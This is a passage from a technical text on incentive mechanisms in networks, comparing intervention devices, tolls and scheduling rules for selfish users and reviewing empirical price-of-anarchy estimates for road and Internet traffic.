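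If the targets are the optimal transmission policy, users who follow them do as well as obedient users would, and the device never jams. No rule can do better. A price can produce the same transmission probabilities, and Canzian and colleagues showed that the right price per unit of transmission probability is the sum of all the users' weights. A user with weight θ then pays θ in total, which is as bad for that user as losing 63 percent of their throughput. Canzian and colleagues count the payments as a loss to the group, so pricing falls short of the optimum in their comparison. If the operator returned the money in equal shares, as a road authority might, that loss would disappear.

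The affine rule leaves in place the equilibria in which two or more users always send, so by the strict definition the price of anarchy is still infinite. But the rule changes which outcome is plausible, because it makes the target the weakly dominant strategy instead of always sending. Under the rule, a user who always sends never does better than at the target, and does worse whenever the others sometimes leave the channel free.

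### One level of interference for everyone

In their earlier Stackelberg contention game, Park and van der Schaar used a simpler device that cannot target individual users. It sends packets on the channel, and these collide with everyone's. Sending with a fixed probability would only make the channel worse, because it would cut every user's success rate by the same fraction whatever they chose. The device therefore has to respond to what the users do.

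It sends with a probability equal to the total relative deviation from the targets,

p_1/t_1 + p_2/t_2 + … + p_n/t_n − n,

or with probability 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1. If everyone else is at their target, a user who exceeds theirs succeeds in proportion to p(2 − p/t), which is the same curve as under the affine rule with r = 1/t. The target is again the best choice. One level of interference can sustain different targets for different users because the device reacts more strongly to users with low targets. If the targets are 1/2 for one user and 1/6 for three others, an excess of 0.05 by the first makes the device send in 10 percent of slots, and the same excess by one of the others makes it send in 30 percent. Any positive throughputs that users can reach with independent transmission probabilities can be an equilibrium under such a rule.

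The disadvantage is that one user's excess hurts everyone. If one of four equal users sends with probability 3/8, the device sends in half the slots, and each of the other three delivers 0.044 packets per slot instead of 0.105. Under the individual rule they would deliver 0.088.

This rule also has more bad equilibria. If all four users send in 5 of every 12 slots, the device sends all the time. It would still do so if any one user stopped completely, so no user can gain by sending less. Park and van der Schaar describe a way to escape such equilibria, in which the manager first relaxes the rule and then tightens it. If all four users are sending half the time, the manager subtracts 7 instead of 4 in the formula. A user who expects the others to carry on as before then does best with a transmission probability of 1/4. Once all four have switched to 1/4, the manager can restore the original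 formula. The method requires that the users' excesses, relative to their targets, are not too far apart.

Users may also deviate together, for example if one transmitter controls several of them. Park and van der Schaar proved that no group of any size can gain this way if and only if the targets are efficient, meaning that no other probabilities would help some users without hurting others. The optimal transmission policy is efficient. Targets of 0.3 and 0.8 for two users are inefficient, because both users deliver more if they cut back together to 0.25 and 0.75.

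If the manager can observe only how often the channel is idle, a similar rule still works, but the manager must give all users the same target.

### Dropping packets at a queue

Gai and colleagues studied a queue whose server drops a share of all arriving packets. The share depends only on the total arrival rate, so the server does not need to identify who sent each packet.

The obvious rule is a sharp threshold. The server drops nothing when the total load is at or below the optimum and everything when it is above. With ten users, a capacity of 1,000 packets per second and equal concern for throughput and delay, the threshold is 500. Everyone sending 50 is an equilibrium, because each user would like to send more but the server would then drop everything. The same reasoning makes any other division of the 500 packets an equilibrium, such as one user sending 455 and the other nine sending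 5 each.

There are infinitely many such equilibria, and how much efficiency they lose depends on how welfare is measured. In this example, the sum of the utilities is the same for all of them. If users care more about throughput, with an exponent α of 2, the sum in the worst equilibrium can be a tenth as large as in the best. If welfare is measured by the product of the utilities, the loss can be infinite, because one user may get nothing.

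Gai and colleagues therefore increase the share of dropped packets linearly, from 0% at one total rate to 100% at a slightly higher rate. Their rule resembles Random Early Detection, a method in which Internet routers drop some packets before their queues fill.

The effect is easiest to see by splitting a user's utility into two factors. Let s be the total rate at which users send, L the total that the server delivers, and λ_i the rate of user i. Then user i's throughput is L · λ_i/s, and the utility is

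(λ_i/s)^α × L^α (μ − L).

The first factor depends on the user's share of the traffic, while the second is the same for all users and is largest at the optimal load. At that load, a small change in L barely changes the second factor, but a larger share still helps, so every user would send a little more. They stop only when the extra dropping has pushed L far enough below the optimum that the loss outweighs the gain from a larger share. Gai and colleagues proved that, for this reason, no linear rule brings the price of anarchy down to exactly 1. A steeper line makes users stop sooner, so the designer can bring the price of anarchy as close to 1 as desired.

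Suppose the drop rate for the ten users rises linearly from zero at a total of 499 packets per second to 100 percent at 510. Each user then sends about 50 packets per second, and the server drops about a tenth of them. Each user delivers 45 packets per second with a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 50 packets and 2 milliseconds at the optimum. The price of anarchy, measured by the sum of utilities, falls from 3.0 to 1.01. For the server to drop only 2 percent of packets, the drop rate would have to climb from zero to 100 percent within a range of about two packets per second, which a server could hardly measure.

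Unlike the rule for ALOHA, this packet-dropping rule punishes users even when they all behave as the designer intends. This is partly because dropping packets also shortens the queue, which makes up for some of what users lose. The type-1 device sends useless packets, which lengthen the queue, and it can sustain the exact optimum even though it too responds only to the total.

With equal users, the linear rule removes the unequal equilibria. If everyone faces the same slope, only equal rates can be best for all of them at once. Gai and colleagues concluded that the equilibrium is unique and that users reach it by repeatedly adjusting to one another's rates. Their proof overlooks cases in which nobody gets any service. If each of the ten users sends 60 packets per second, any nine of them send 540, so the server drops everything whatever the tenth does. The same can happen under the threshold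 rule. This could matter in practice, because selfish users send 91 each without a rule. If the operator then switched on either rule, all service would stop, and no user could restore it by cutting back alone. The operator would probably have to tighten the rule gradually, as in Park and van der Schaar's method for the radio channel.

### Fair Share queueing

The server can also punish overuse through the order in which it handles packets. In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker proposed a scheduling rule called Fair Share that needs no target. The server gives top priority to all packets from the user with the lowest rate, and to the same number of packets per second from every other user. It gives second priority to the remaining packets from the user with the next lowest rate, and to packets at an equal rate from each heavier user, and so on. It handles lower-priority packets only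 when no higher-priority packet is waiting.

Suppose nine users each send 50 packets per second to a server that handles 1,000, and a tenth user sends 250. In an ordinary first-come, first-served queue, everyone's packets take 3.3 milliseconds on average. Under Fair Share, the nine light users' packets take 2 milliseconds and the heavy user's take 5.7. The light users' packets would still take 2 milliseconds if the heavy user sent 1,000 per second. The total number of packets waiting is the same under both rules, so the server loses no capacity by using Fair Share.

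This arrangement makes users bear the queueing their own traffic causes. If all ten send at the same rate and one sends slightly more, the extra queue is all that user's packets. If one sends slightly less, that user's queue is as short as if all ten had cut back. So when users are alike, each faces the same trade-off between throughput and queueing as the group does. Suppose each user's payoff is the packets they send per second minus 250 times the average number of their packets in the queue. The best equal rate is 50 packets per second, which gives each user a payoff of 25. With first come, first served, users send 69 and get a payoff of only 13, but under Fair Share they send 50.

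Shenker proved that if only the users know their own preferences, no scheduling rule can guarantee an efficient equilibrium for every mixture of preferences. Unlike first come, first served, Fair Share does guarantee that there is only one equilibrium, that it is fair, and that users reach it easily by making small adjustments and keeping those that help.

Shenker also assumed that users do not become more willing to accept queueing as they send more, but the users in Gai and colleagues' model do. If all ten sent 50 packets per second under Fair Share, one of them would prefer to send 250, which would bring five times the throughput with 2.9 times the delay. Fair Share would therefore not keep usage at the optimum, but the other nine users would be no worse off.

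### What the rules assume

A manager who cares about the users has a reason not to carry out the threat. When the device jams an acknowledgement, the user who sent the packet loses and nobody gains, since the packet has already taken up the slot. If users expect the manager to relent, they will go back to sending all the time. Park and van der Schaar therefore assume that the manager can commit to the rule, for example by building it into the device. In their Stackelberg contention game, the manager's payoff is zero whenever users miss the target, whatever the device does, so punishing them does not lower the manager's payoff, as it would if the manager were benevolent.

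The rules for ALOHA also assume a fixed set of users, since the targets depend on how many there are. A small error does little harm. If four users each send a quarter of the time and a fifth joins at the same rate, the channel delivers 0.396 packets per slot instead of the best possible 0.410. If the number of users doubles to eight and the targets stay at a quarter, it delivers 0.27 instead of 0.39.

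Users who come and go quickly are a greater problem, because the device needs time to measure how often they send. Park and van der Schaar assume that this time is short compared with the session. In a group of four, a user who always sends delivers four times as much as each of the others did before, until the device cuts the user off. The user therefore gains by always sending if the measurement takes more than a quarter of the user's stay, or more than a tenth in a group of ten.

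Park and van der Schaar (2010), in *Intervention Mechanism Design for Networks With Selfish Users*, point out that a manager can sustain a given target on a radio channel without knowing users' preferences. The strength 1/t depends only on the target, and the rule works for any user who prefers more throughput to less. A price, however, has to match the user's valuation. If the manager sets the price so that a user of weight 1 sends a quarter of the time, a user of weight 2 will send half the time.

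When the manager has to choose the best target, pricing has an advantage that Park and van der Schaar do not discuss. The optimal price is the same for everyone and depends only on the sum of the weights, and each user responds to it by choosing the right transmission probability without revealing their own weight. An intervention rule needs a separate target for each user, so the manager must know each weight, and users have a reason to exaggerate theirs. If four users each have weight 1 and one of them claims a weight of 3, that user's target rises from a quarter of the slots to half. Neither paper offers a way to make users report truthfully.

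The required strength of the rule does not depend on preferences only because radio users in this model care about a single thing. Users of a queue weigh throughput against delay, and the right response to an extra packet depends on how much weight they give each. The type-1 device that sends nine useless packets for each excess packet is right for users who weigh the two equally. Fair Share avoids this problem because it does not target a particular rate.

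### Leaving the punishment to the users

Users who meet repeatedly can also restrain one another without an intervention device. Suppose that four users each send a quarter of the time, and that if one of them ever sends more, all of them will send in every slot from then on. The threat is believable because always sending is an equilibrium. A user who breaks the agreement gets four times the normal throughput for one round and nothing afterwards. The user therefore gains nothing by doing so if the chance of another round is always at least 75 percent, which means the users expect to meet for at least four rounds on average. For ten users the chance must be at least 90 percent. According to the folk theorem, a result in game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any reasonable outcome in this way. Park and van der Schaar compare the range of outcomes their own rule can achieve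 with the theorem's.

Canzian and colleagues decide against using repeated games because every user would have to track past behaviour, detect those who break the agreement, and coordinate the punishment. Many radio users also never meet again. An intervention device takes over these tasks, can act within a single session, and can punish one user without harming the rest if it can tell users apart. In a network without a trusted manager, however, punishment by the users may be the only option.

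## Tolls and intervention rules when use is measured with errors

A price and an intervention rule can lead the users of a radio channel to the same transmission probabilities. If the designer can measure use exactly, the choice between them depends mostly on what happens to the money. Measurement errors add another difference, because they disrupt a price far less than a punishment.

### A price for sending

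In the ALOHA model of Canzian and colleagues, a linear price charges user k the amount c · p_k, where p_k is the user's transmission probability. The part of the user's payoff that depends on p_k is then θ_k ln p_k − c p_k. Its slope, θ_k/p_k − c, is zero at

p_k = θ_k / c.

At the best price, Θ, the sum of all the weights, this gives the optimal transmission policy.

At any price c, user k pays c · θ_k/c = θ_k, because use is inversely proportional to the price. Together the users pay Θ, so at the best price their welfare is exactly Θ lower than under the affine intervention rule, under which no intervention is ever needed.

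Park and van der Schaar distinguish a benevolent manager, who values only the users' payoffs and in effect treats their payments as lost, from one who maximises total welfare and treats payments as transfers. For the second manager, tolls and intervention rules are equally good. Canzian and colleagues take the first view and object that it is unclear what to do with the money unless a profit-making company runs the network. The operator could, however, spend it on the network.

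Returning the money in equal shares also removes the loss, but in a small group it changes behaviour. If four users of weight 1 face the right price of 4 and share the revenue equally, each gets back a quarter of their own payment. The effective price is then 3, so they send a third of the time instead of a quarter. The operator can avoid this by refunding each user the average of what the other three paid.

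### How errors affect a price and a punishment

A device observes only what happens in each slot, so it has to estimate users' transmission probabilities. Park and van der Schaar suggest estimating user i's probability, p_i, from the slots in which everyone else is silent. In those slots user i either delivers a packet or leaves the channel idle, so the share with a delivery is an estimate of p_i. If four users each transmit a quarter of the time, the three other than i are all silent in about 42 of every 100 slots. The estimate is then typically off by about 0.07 after 100 slots and about 0.02 after 1,000.

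Canzian and colleagues model the measurement error as a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. A linear price overcharges users as often as it undercharges them, so the average bill is right and users choose as they would without errors. The average bill is too high only when a user's transmission probability is below ε, because an estimate cannot be negative. With twenty equal users and ε = 0.1, each should transmit 5 percent of the time, and the average bill is 12.5 percent too high.

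Errors do not cancel under an intervention rule, because the device jams acknowledgements when the estimate is above the target but does not compensate the user when it is below. Under the gentlest affine rule that deters overuse, a user who sends exactly at a target t loses an average share ε/(4t) of their acknowledgements, provided t is at least ε. With ε = 0.1, this share is 10 percent for four users and 25 percent for ten, and it rises towards a half as the group grows.

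Errors do more harm when the device can only disturb the whole channel. Park and van der Schaar derived a rule that keeps users at their targets in this case, but with four equal users and errors of at most 0.01, the device still has to send in 14 percent of slots when everybody complies. Coarse readings do less harm than noisy ones. If the device can tell only which tenth of the range a user's probability is in, users move to the top of their tenth, so the manager has to choose targets such as 0.2 or 0.3. With four users, a target of 0.3 gives a total throughput less than 3 percent below the best.

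### Who knows about the errors

The effect of the errors also depends on who is aware of them. Canzian and colleagues compare three cases.

In the first case, neither the designer nor the users know that the measurements contain errors, so everyone behaves as if they were exact. A price still produces the optimal transmission probabilities, while the intervention rule jams compliant users. Canzian and colleagues nevertheless rank intervention above pricing at every group size, because even a user who loses half their acknowledgements loses only 0.69 θ in utility, whereas paying the price lowers utility by at least θ. If the operator refunds the money, pricing is better at every group size.

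In the second case, only the designer knows about the errors and can raise the targets a little so that the device punishes fewer compliant users. With ten users and ε = 0.1, the best target is 0.1225 instead of 0.1, which increases each user's throughput by only about 3.5 percent. For up to ten users, knowing about the errors does not change the best price. Canzian and colleagues argue that users may stay unaware of the errors for a long time, since a drop in throughput could equally come from other users sending more.

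In the third case everybody knows, and a much harsher rule becomes useful. The designer sets the threshold at p* + ε, where p* is the optimal transmission probability, and jams every acknowledgement of a user whose estimate is above it. A user who sends at p* is never in danger, because the error cannot exceed ε. One who sends at p* + x loses a share x/(2ε) of their acknowledgements, so their throughput is proportional to

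(p* + x) · (1 − x/(2ε)).

If p* is at least 2ε, a user's success factor falls as soon as they send with probability above p*. With ε = 0.1 and four users, someone who sends 30 percent of the time instead of 25 loses a quarter of their acknowledgements, and their success factor falls from 0.25 to 0.225. At this ε, the rule therefore achieves the full optimum for up to five equal users without punishing anyone.

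With ten users, p* is only 0.1. Someone who sends 15 percent of the time would again lose a quarter of the acknowledgements, but the success factor would rise from 0.1 to 0.1125, so the risk is worth taking. For groups of more than five, Canzian and colleagues set the threshold at 3ε. Users then send with probability 2ε, or 20 percent of the time, however many of them there are, and collisions multiply. The table gives the total packets delivered per slot for equal users and ε = 0.1, calculated from their formulas:

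| Users | Optimum | Price, everybody knows | Gentle rule, nobody knows | Harsh rule, everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Canzian and colleagues find that, when everyone has complete information, intervention beats pricing for up to about 15 users and pricing does better in larger groups. With measurement errors of up to 0.2, they find that pricing overtakes intervention at about nine users. Both comparisons count the payments as lost.

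The figure of 15 also depends on using a rule that never punishes compliant users. Canzian and colleagues searched all affine rules and found that with ten or more users, it is better to lower the threshold and accept some mistaken punishment. Under the best threshold with full punishment, each of 16 users sends about 12 percent of the time and loses 41 percent of their acknowledgements. Each delivers 0.0106 packets per slot, compared with 0.0070 under the rule that avoids mistaken punishment. A user who pays the price is as well off as one who delivers 0.0076 packets per slot for free, so intervention is still better with 16 users. But the paying user delivers 0.0215 packets per slot, so if the money is returned to users, pricing is about twice as good as intervention.

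### Punishing on uncertain evidence

The harsh rule works perfectly in small groups only because the error has a fixed limit, so an estimate above the threshold proves that the user sent too much. Errors from counting packets have no such limit, since a user who sends a quarter of the time may by chance send in most of the slots the device measures.

Park and van der Schaar studied games with finitely many choices and signals, where a signal is whatever the intervention device observes. They proved that if every signal can occur under every behaviour, no intervention rule achieves the best possible performance unless users would behave optimally without intervention. To deter overuse, the device must punish after some signal, but that signal sometimes occurs when everybody complies, and the punishment then lowers performance.

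Their example has two users who each choose low use, 1, or high use, 1.19. The quality of service is either 5 or 1, and a user's payoff is the quality times their use. The device observes only the quality, and can shut the service down. Quality is good 80 percent of the time if one user chooses high use and 65 percent if both do. The results depend on how often it is good when both choose low use:

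| Chance of good quality when both choose low use | Payoff without intervention | Best payoff with intervention | Payoff if both obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.28 | 4.28 | 4.60 |
| 0.94 | 4.28 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| 0.96 | 4.28 | 4.81 | 4.84 |

In the last row, the device shuts the service down about 80 percent of the time when it detects poor quality. This is just often enough to make high use unprofitable, and it rarely hurts compliant users, because they get poor quality only 4 percent of the time.

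If the chance of good quality is 0.94 when both users choose low use, even a shutdown after every poor reading does not keep them there. A user who switches to high use gets good quality only 80 percent of the time, but the extra use more than makes up for it, since 0.8 × 1.19 is 0.952, which exceeds 0.94. The same threat does deter a user whose partner has chosen high use, because 0.65 × 1.19 is less than 0.8. Under the best rule, each user therefore chooses at random, with low use about 69 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.90 instead, the evidence is so weak that the device does best not to intervene.

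Collecting better evidence takes longer, which gives a cheater more time to profit. *Designing Incentive Schemes Based on Intervention* (Park and van der Schaar, 2010) examines this tradeoff on a channel with five users and a session of 100 slots. Each user sends either 20 percent of the time, which is optimal, or 80 percent. The intervention device can detect only whether a slot is idle or busy. It monitors the channel for a test period, then sets the level of jamming for the rest of the session.

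Until the jamming starts, a lone cheater delivers 0.33 packets per slot, four times the fair amount. If the device listens for only one slot, it gets too little information to deter cheating, and if it listens for 21 or more, the punishment comes too late. The best test period is 18 slots. About six of them should be idle if everybody complies, and one or two if one user cheats. The device jams the channel completely if it counts two idle slots or fewer, and partly if it counts three. Total throughput is 0.37, compared with 0.41 if the device could observe the users exactly and immediately. Longer sessions should reduce this loss, because the device could listen for longer and still jam the same share of the session.

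### What each method needs

Tolls and intervention rules both need a device that measures use, and to treat users individually the device must be able to match packets to users. Tolls also need a secure way to collect money. Canzian and colleagues stress that users may find ways to avoid paying but cannot avoid intervention while they use the network. An intervention rule needs a device that can block or degrade service. An access point or router can often do this already, but a channel without one would need such a device added.

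Park and van der Schaar point out that a designer who sets prices has to know how much users value money, which is subjective and hard to observe, while data rates are easy to measure. They also argue that prices are unfair because they shift use towards people with high incomes.

*Intervention in Power Control Games With Selfish Users* (2011) compares the methods by how much users must communicate. In power control, each transmitter chooses the strength of its signal, which interferes with the others. Under intervention, users send the designer no information, so they cannot lie. This advantage holds when the designer can choose the targets without asking users, for example by giving every user of an ALOHA channel an equal share of the slots, but not when the targets depend on users' valuations.

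### Users who misstate their valuations

Economists often use auctions to find out how much bidders value something. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy because the bid decides only whether the bidder wins, not what they pay. Canzian, Xiao and colleagues (2012), in *Designing Information Revelation and Intervention with an Application to Flow Control*, note that the auction fails if bidders can escape payment, since they can then bid any amount. The auction also does not stop the loser from using the channel.

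They proposed a system without money. Users report their valuations, the manager recommends a level of use to each, and an intervention device punishes anyone who does not follow the recommendation. They proved that this system can achieve the same result as if users were honest and obedient exactly when two conditions hold. First, the device can sustain the optimal use for every combination of valuations without punishing anyone who complies. Second, no user can gain, on average, by misreporting if everyone then follows the recommendations.

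The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose two users share a server that handles 1,000 packets per second. Each cares equally about throughput and delay, so a user's payoff is their rate times the spare capacity. A manager who wants to maximise the product of the payoffs recommends 250 packets per second each, giving each user a payoff of 125,000. If one user falsely claims to care twice as much about throughput as about delay, the manager recommends 400 for that user and 200 for the other, and the liar's payoff rises to 160,000. If the same user claims to care ten times as much, the manager recommends 769 and 77, and the server is then so busy that the liar's payoff falls to 118,000.

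So a user gains from a small exaggeration but not a large one. If this user could report only 1 or 10, they would tell the truth. Canzian and colleagues proved that full efficiency is impossible if the possible valuations are close enough together, because someone always gains by reporting the next higher value. The manager could discourage this by giving less to those who report the higher value, but would then give too little to users who really have it.

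On an ALOHA channel, a user gains even from grossly exaggerating their weight, because users always want to send more. If one of four equal users claims a weight of 3 instead of 1, their throughput rises from 0.105 to 0.29 packets per slot.

A manager who sets a price also has to ask users for their weights, but false reports do less harm. A false report changes the common price but not anyone's total bill. If one of the four equal users claims a weight of one half, the price falls from 4 to 3.5 and all four send 29 percent of the time. That user's throughput falls slightly, from 0.105 to 0.104, because the others send more too. Users whose weights differ from the rest do have a reason to lie, but the gain is smaller. A user of weight 3 among three users of weight 1 can claim a weight of 1 and raise their throughput from 0.29 to 0.32.

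## Evidence from roads, the Internet and experiments

Researchers can measure, at least roughly, the total time drivers spend on a road network, but they have to calculate the least time those drivers could spend, because no city has ever assigned all its drivers to the routes that minimize total time. Every estimate of the price of anarchy therefore depends on a model of where people want to go and how delays rise with traffic. Published estimates run from about 1.001 to more than 2.

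### Estimates for real roads

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) simulated traffic on the principal roads of Boston, London and New York. Their Boston map has 88 intersections and 246 one-way links. They gave every link a speed of 35 miles per hour when empty and a capacity of 2,000 vehicles per hour per lane. The delay on a link grows with the tenth power of its traffic, and at capacity it adds 20 percent to the empty-road travel time. They sent all the traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common and, for each volume of traffic, calculated the equilibrium and the flow with the lowest total travel time.

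In Boston, the ratio peaked at about 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles per hour. It reached 1.24 in London, for trips between Borough and Farringdon Underground stations, and 1.28 in New York, for trips from Washington Market Park to the Queens Midtown Tunnel. At the Boston peak, trips took 30 percent longer than necessary, so drivers wasted about 23 percent of their travel time, not the 30 percent that Youn and colleagues describe.

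These are the highest values at any volume of traffic, not typical ones. All the drivers in each city also make the same journey, with no other traffic on the roads. Youn and colleagues found similar results for other start and end points, but a real rush hour mixes many journeys.

"Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks" also tests for Braess's paradox by closing one street at a time in models of three cities. Closing most streets made trips longer, but closing any one of six streets in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York made them shorter. Which streets have this effect depends on where drivers are going, so a city cannot use these results to choose which streets to close.

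Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues started from measurements instead, in a paper with the same main title, *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2016). They had average speeds on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts for every minute of 2012. They converted the speeds into traffic flows with a standard model and estimated how many people travelled between each pair of places. They assumed the drivers were at equilibrium and worked backwards to the delay function that best fitted the flows. With that function and the estimated journeys, they calculated the best possible flow.

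Over the afternoon peaks of April 2012, the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 on each of three highway networks, with 24, 74 and 258 links. This would mean that better routes could cut total travel time by about a third. On the 74-link network, the daily figures ranged from near 1 to more than 2.2.

Zhang and colleagues warn that all these numbers are estimates, and some of the approximations matter a good deal. Their method for estimating journeys assumes uncongested roads, but they applied it to the rush hour and corrected the result afterwards. They fitted the delay function on the smallest network, which contains only interstate highways, and used it for the other two. They also compared the modelled optimum with the observed flows rather than the modelled equilibrium, so measurement errors and drivers' mistakes, as well as selfishness, can raise the ratio.

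Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, estimated an upper limit on the price of anarchy in Singapore without calculating an optimum. They used data from 15,875 school students who had carried sensors that logged their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. They compared the time of each student's morning trip to school with the time Google's directions service gave for the same trip in light traffic. No plan can make trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so the ratio of the two times is at least as large as the price of anarchy.

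The ratio was 1.34 for all students. An earlier version of the study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), had put the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. The figure of 1.34 combines a ratio of 1.18 for students on buses and trains with one of 1.86 for those in cars. The average trip in light traffic takes 28 minutes by public transport and 12 by car, so bus and train trips dominate the combined figure. The theory is mainly about drivers, and for them an upper limit of 1.86 rules out very little.

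Few schools are in the city centre, where many offices are, so the sample of students may also miss some of the worst traffic.

Roocroft, Punzo and Ramli (2025), in *System optimal routing and distribution of benefits on national road networks*, studied England's motorways and main trunk roads using data from about 7,000 roadside sensor sites for the year ending in August 2019. They modelled the network as 278 links and fitted a separate delay function to each of the 231 links with enough data. The price of anarchy was 1.0015 in the morning, 1.0014 in the middle of the day and 1.0011 in the late afternoon. System-optimal routing would have cut total travel time in the morning from 87,797 hours to 87,662.

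Roocroft and colleagues give three reasons for such low figures. Trips on these roads are long even without traffic, so the possible savings are a small part of total travel time. Drivers have few alternative routes. The model also averages traffic over periods of four to six hours, which smooths out the peaks in congestion.

The model's errors are far larger than the loss it estimates. Its total travel times were 5 to 11 percent below the observed ones, and its flow on a typical link was off by about a quarter. Some of the error cancels out because Roocroft and colleagues calculated both the equilibrium and the optimum with the same model. Their result is good evidence that the loss on these roads is small, but not that it is exactly 0.1 percent.

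Roocroft and colleagues also list earlier estimates, some of which appear in the last three rows of this table:

| Place | Where the traffic figures came from | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, London, New York | Assumed, one journey at a time | Up to 1.30, 1.24 and 1.28 |
| Eastern Massachusetts | Measured speeds | 1.5 on average |
| Singapore | Recorded trips of students | At most 1.34, or 1.86 for cars |
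| England's main roads | Roadside sensors | 1.0011 to 1.0015 |
| Santiago, Anaheim, Chicago | Assumed, many journeys | 1.06 to 1.09 |
| Sioux Falls | Assumed, varying number of journeys | 1 to 1.1 |
| Beijing | Assumed, varying number of journeys | 1 |

### Why the estimates are below the worst case

With the fourth-power formula that planners use, the worst possible price of anarchy is 2.15. It gets that high only if congestion causes almost all the travel time on some road. Real trips take time even on empty roads, and no routing plan can save that time.

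Roughgarden's argument bounds this effect one link at a time. Suppose a link takes d(x) = t(1 + 0.15(x/c)⁴) minutes when it carries traffic x, where t is the time on the empty road and c is its capacity. If the link carries x at equilibrium and y at the optimum, it adds at most y · (d(x) − d(y)) to the waste. This bound is largest when y is about two thirds of x, where it equals 53.5 percent of the time that drivers on the link lose to congestion. Adding up over all links shows that, on any network, better routes can save at most 53.5 percent of the time lost to congestion. For affine delays the limit is 25 percent.

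If congestion accounts for a share s of all travel time, the price of anarchy is therefore at most 1/(1 − 0.535s):

| Average trip compared with the same trip on empty roads | Highest possible price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 1.15 times as long | 1.08 |
| 1.5 times | 1.22 |
| 2 times | 1.37 |
| 3 times | 1.55 |
| No limit | 2.15 |

If car trips in Singapore take 1.86 times as long as they would on empty roads, congestion accounts for 46 percent of the travel time, and the price of anarchy for drivers is at most 1.33. This assumes that the planners' formula fits the city's roads and that the students' trips are typical.

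The average of 1.5 for eastern Massachusetts is harder to believe. If delay grows with the fourth power of flow, an average that high requires the average trip to take more than 2.6 times as long as on empty roads. Zhang and colleagues fitted their own delay function, which may be steeper, but even with a sixth power the average trip would have to take more than twice as long. Their average also includes weekends, and on the one Sunday they examined closely there was almost no congestion anywhere. Errors in the flows and journeys probably account for some of the 1.5.

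The price of anarchy also depends on the level of traffic. In Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues' model of Sioux Falls, it is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour. The usual traffic is about ten times that, well past the range where selfish routing does the most harm, and the price of anarchy is again close to 1. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues take the Singapore study as a sign that the roads there are often lightly congested. This interpretation fits the combined figure better than the figure for cars.

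Traffic can be bad even when the price of anarchy is low, because the ratio is calculated for a fixed number of drivers and so leaves out the loss from too many people driving. Monnot and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how well a network works by comparing travel times with those on empty roads, a ratio they call the stress of catastrophe. However, this ratio also counts delays that nobody could avoid.

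A city could get much of the possible gain without controlling every driver. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, by Çolak, Lima and González, combines the road networks of five cities with morning peak travel demand estimated from billions of mobile phone records. The paper simulates central routing that gives varying weight to the common good, and a moderate weight was enough for significant savings. The reason can be seen on Pigou's roads, where controlling a quarter of the drivers gives three quarters of the possible saving because the first drivers to leave the narrow road relieve it when it is most crowded.

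### Do commuters reach an equilibrium?

All the estimates except the one for Singapore assume that drivers are at or near equilibrium. The Singapore data allow a partial test of this assumption. Among students who used the same means of transport every day, about 94 percent also took the same route every day. This suggests that their behaviour had settled, but they may have settled on routes that were not their best options.

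To find out whether the students had chosen well, Monnot and colleagues compared those who lived in the same 400-metre square, went to the same school by the same means of transport and left within the same 20 minutes. Students who were not the fastest in their group took on average about 6 minutes longer than the fastest. The median gap was 4 minutes and 40 seconds, and the average trip took about 29 minutes. One student in twenty took over 22 minutes longer than the fastest.

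Some of these gaps come from differences in walking distance or from waiting for a bus. Monnot and colleagues note that some students may also prefer a cheaper or cooler route, or one they can share with friends. Still, gaps of this size matter for the theory, because Cheng and Jiang showed that even much smaller departures from the quickest route can noticeably change total travel time.

Monnot and colleagues found one more sign of stability. In about half of the 230 groups that had the same members on at least two days, the same student was fastest every time. But the groups in their data averaged only two or three members, and in a group of two the same student would be fastest on both days half the time by chance.

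### Routes and speeds on the Internet

Network operators normally choose the routes on the Internet, but users can choose their own if their computers forward packets for one another in an overlay network. In *On Selfish Routing in Internet-Like Environments*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2004) simulated what would happen if many users did this, using realistic network maps and traffic. They calculated the equilibrium directly because simulating each user's moves would have taken too long.

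The average delay at equilibrium was close to the optimum, and it could be much lower than with the operators' own routes. Traffic that stayed on those routes was no worse off. These results are far from the theoretical worst case, since the price of anarchy has no upper limit for links that behave like queues.

Selfish users often achieved their low delays, however, by crowding onto certain links, which operators try to prevent. Operators also adjust their routes to the traffic they see. Selfish users then change their paths, which shifts the traffic and forces the operators to adjust again. Qiu and colleagues found that this can make the operators' efforts much less effective.

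The study by Qiu and colleagues considered only users who want low delay, and it held the amount of traffic fixed, although Internet users can also choose how fast to send. In networks with overlays, its method found one equilibrium where there may be several, so it does not show how bad the worst one could be.

A congestion-control algorithm adjusts how fast a program sends data. The most common one, CUBIC, speeds up until a router drops a packet and then slows down. Google's BBR instead estimates the capacity of the slowest link on the path and sends at about that rate, so an occasional lost packet hardly slows it. In tests, a single BBR connection took about 40 percent of the capacity of a link it shared with up to 16 connections using older algorithms.

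This turns the choice of algorithm into a game. Suppose ten users share a link, and those with BBR together always get 40 percent of it. The first user to adopt BBR goes from 10 percent to 40, and the other nine fall to 6.7 percent each. More users then switch until four have BBR and six have CUBIC. Everyone has 10 percent again, and anyone who changed algorithm would get less. The real shares depend on how many packets the router can store, but researchers who modelled the choice as a game also found equilibria in which both algorithms survive. In this simple version, the users lose no throughput, and only those who switch early gain.

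### People and software in Braess's network

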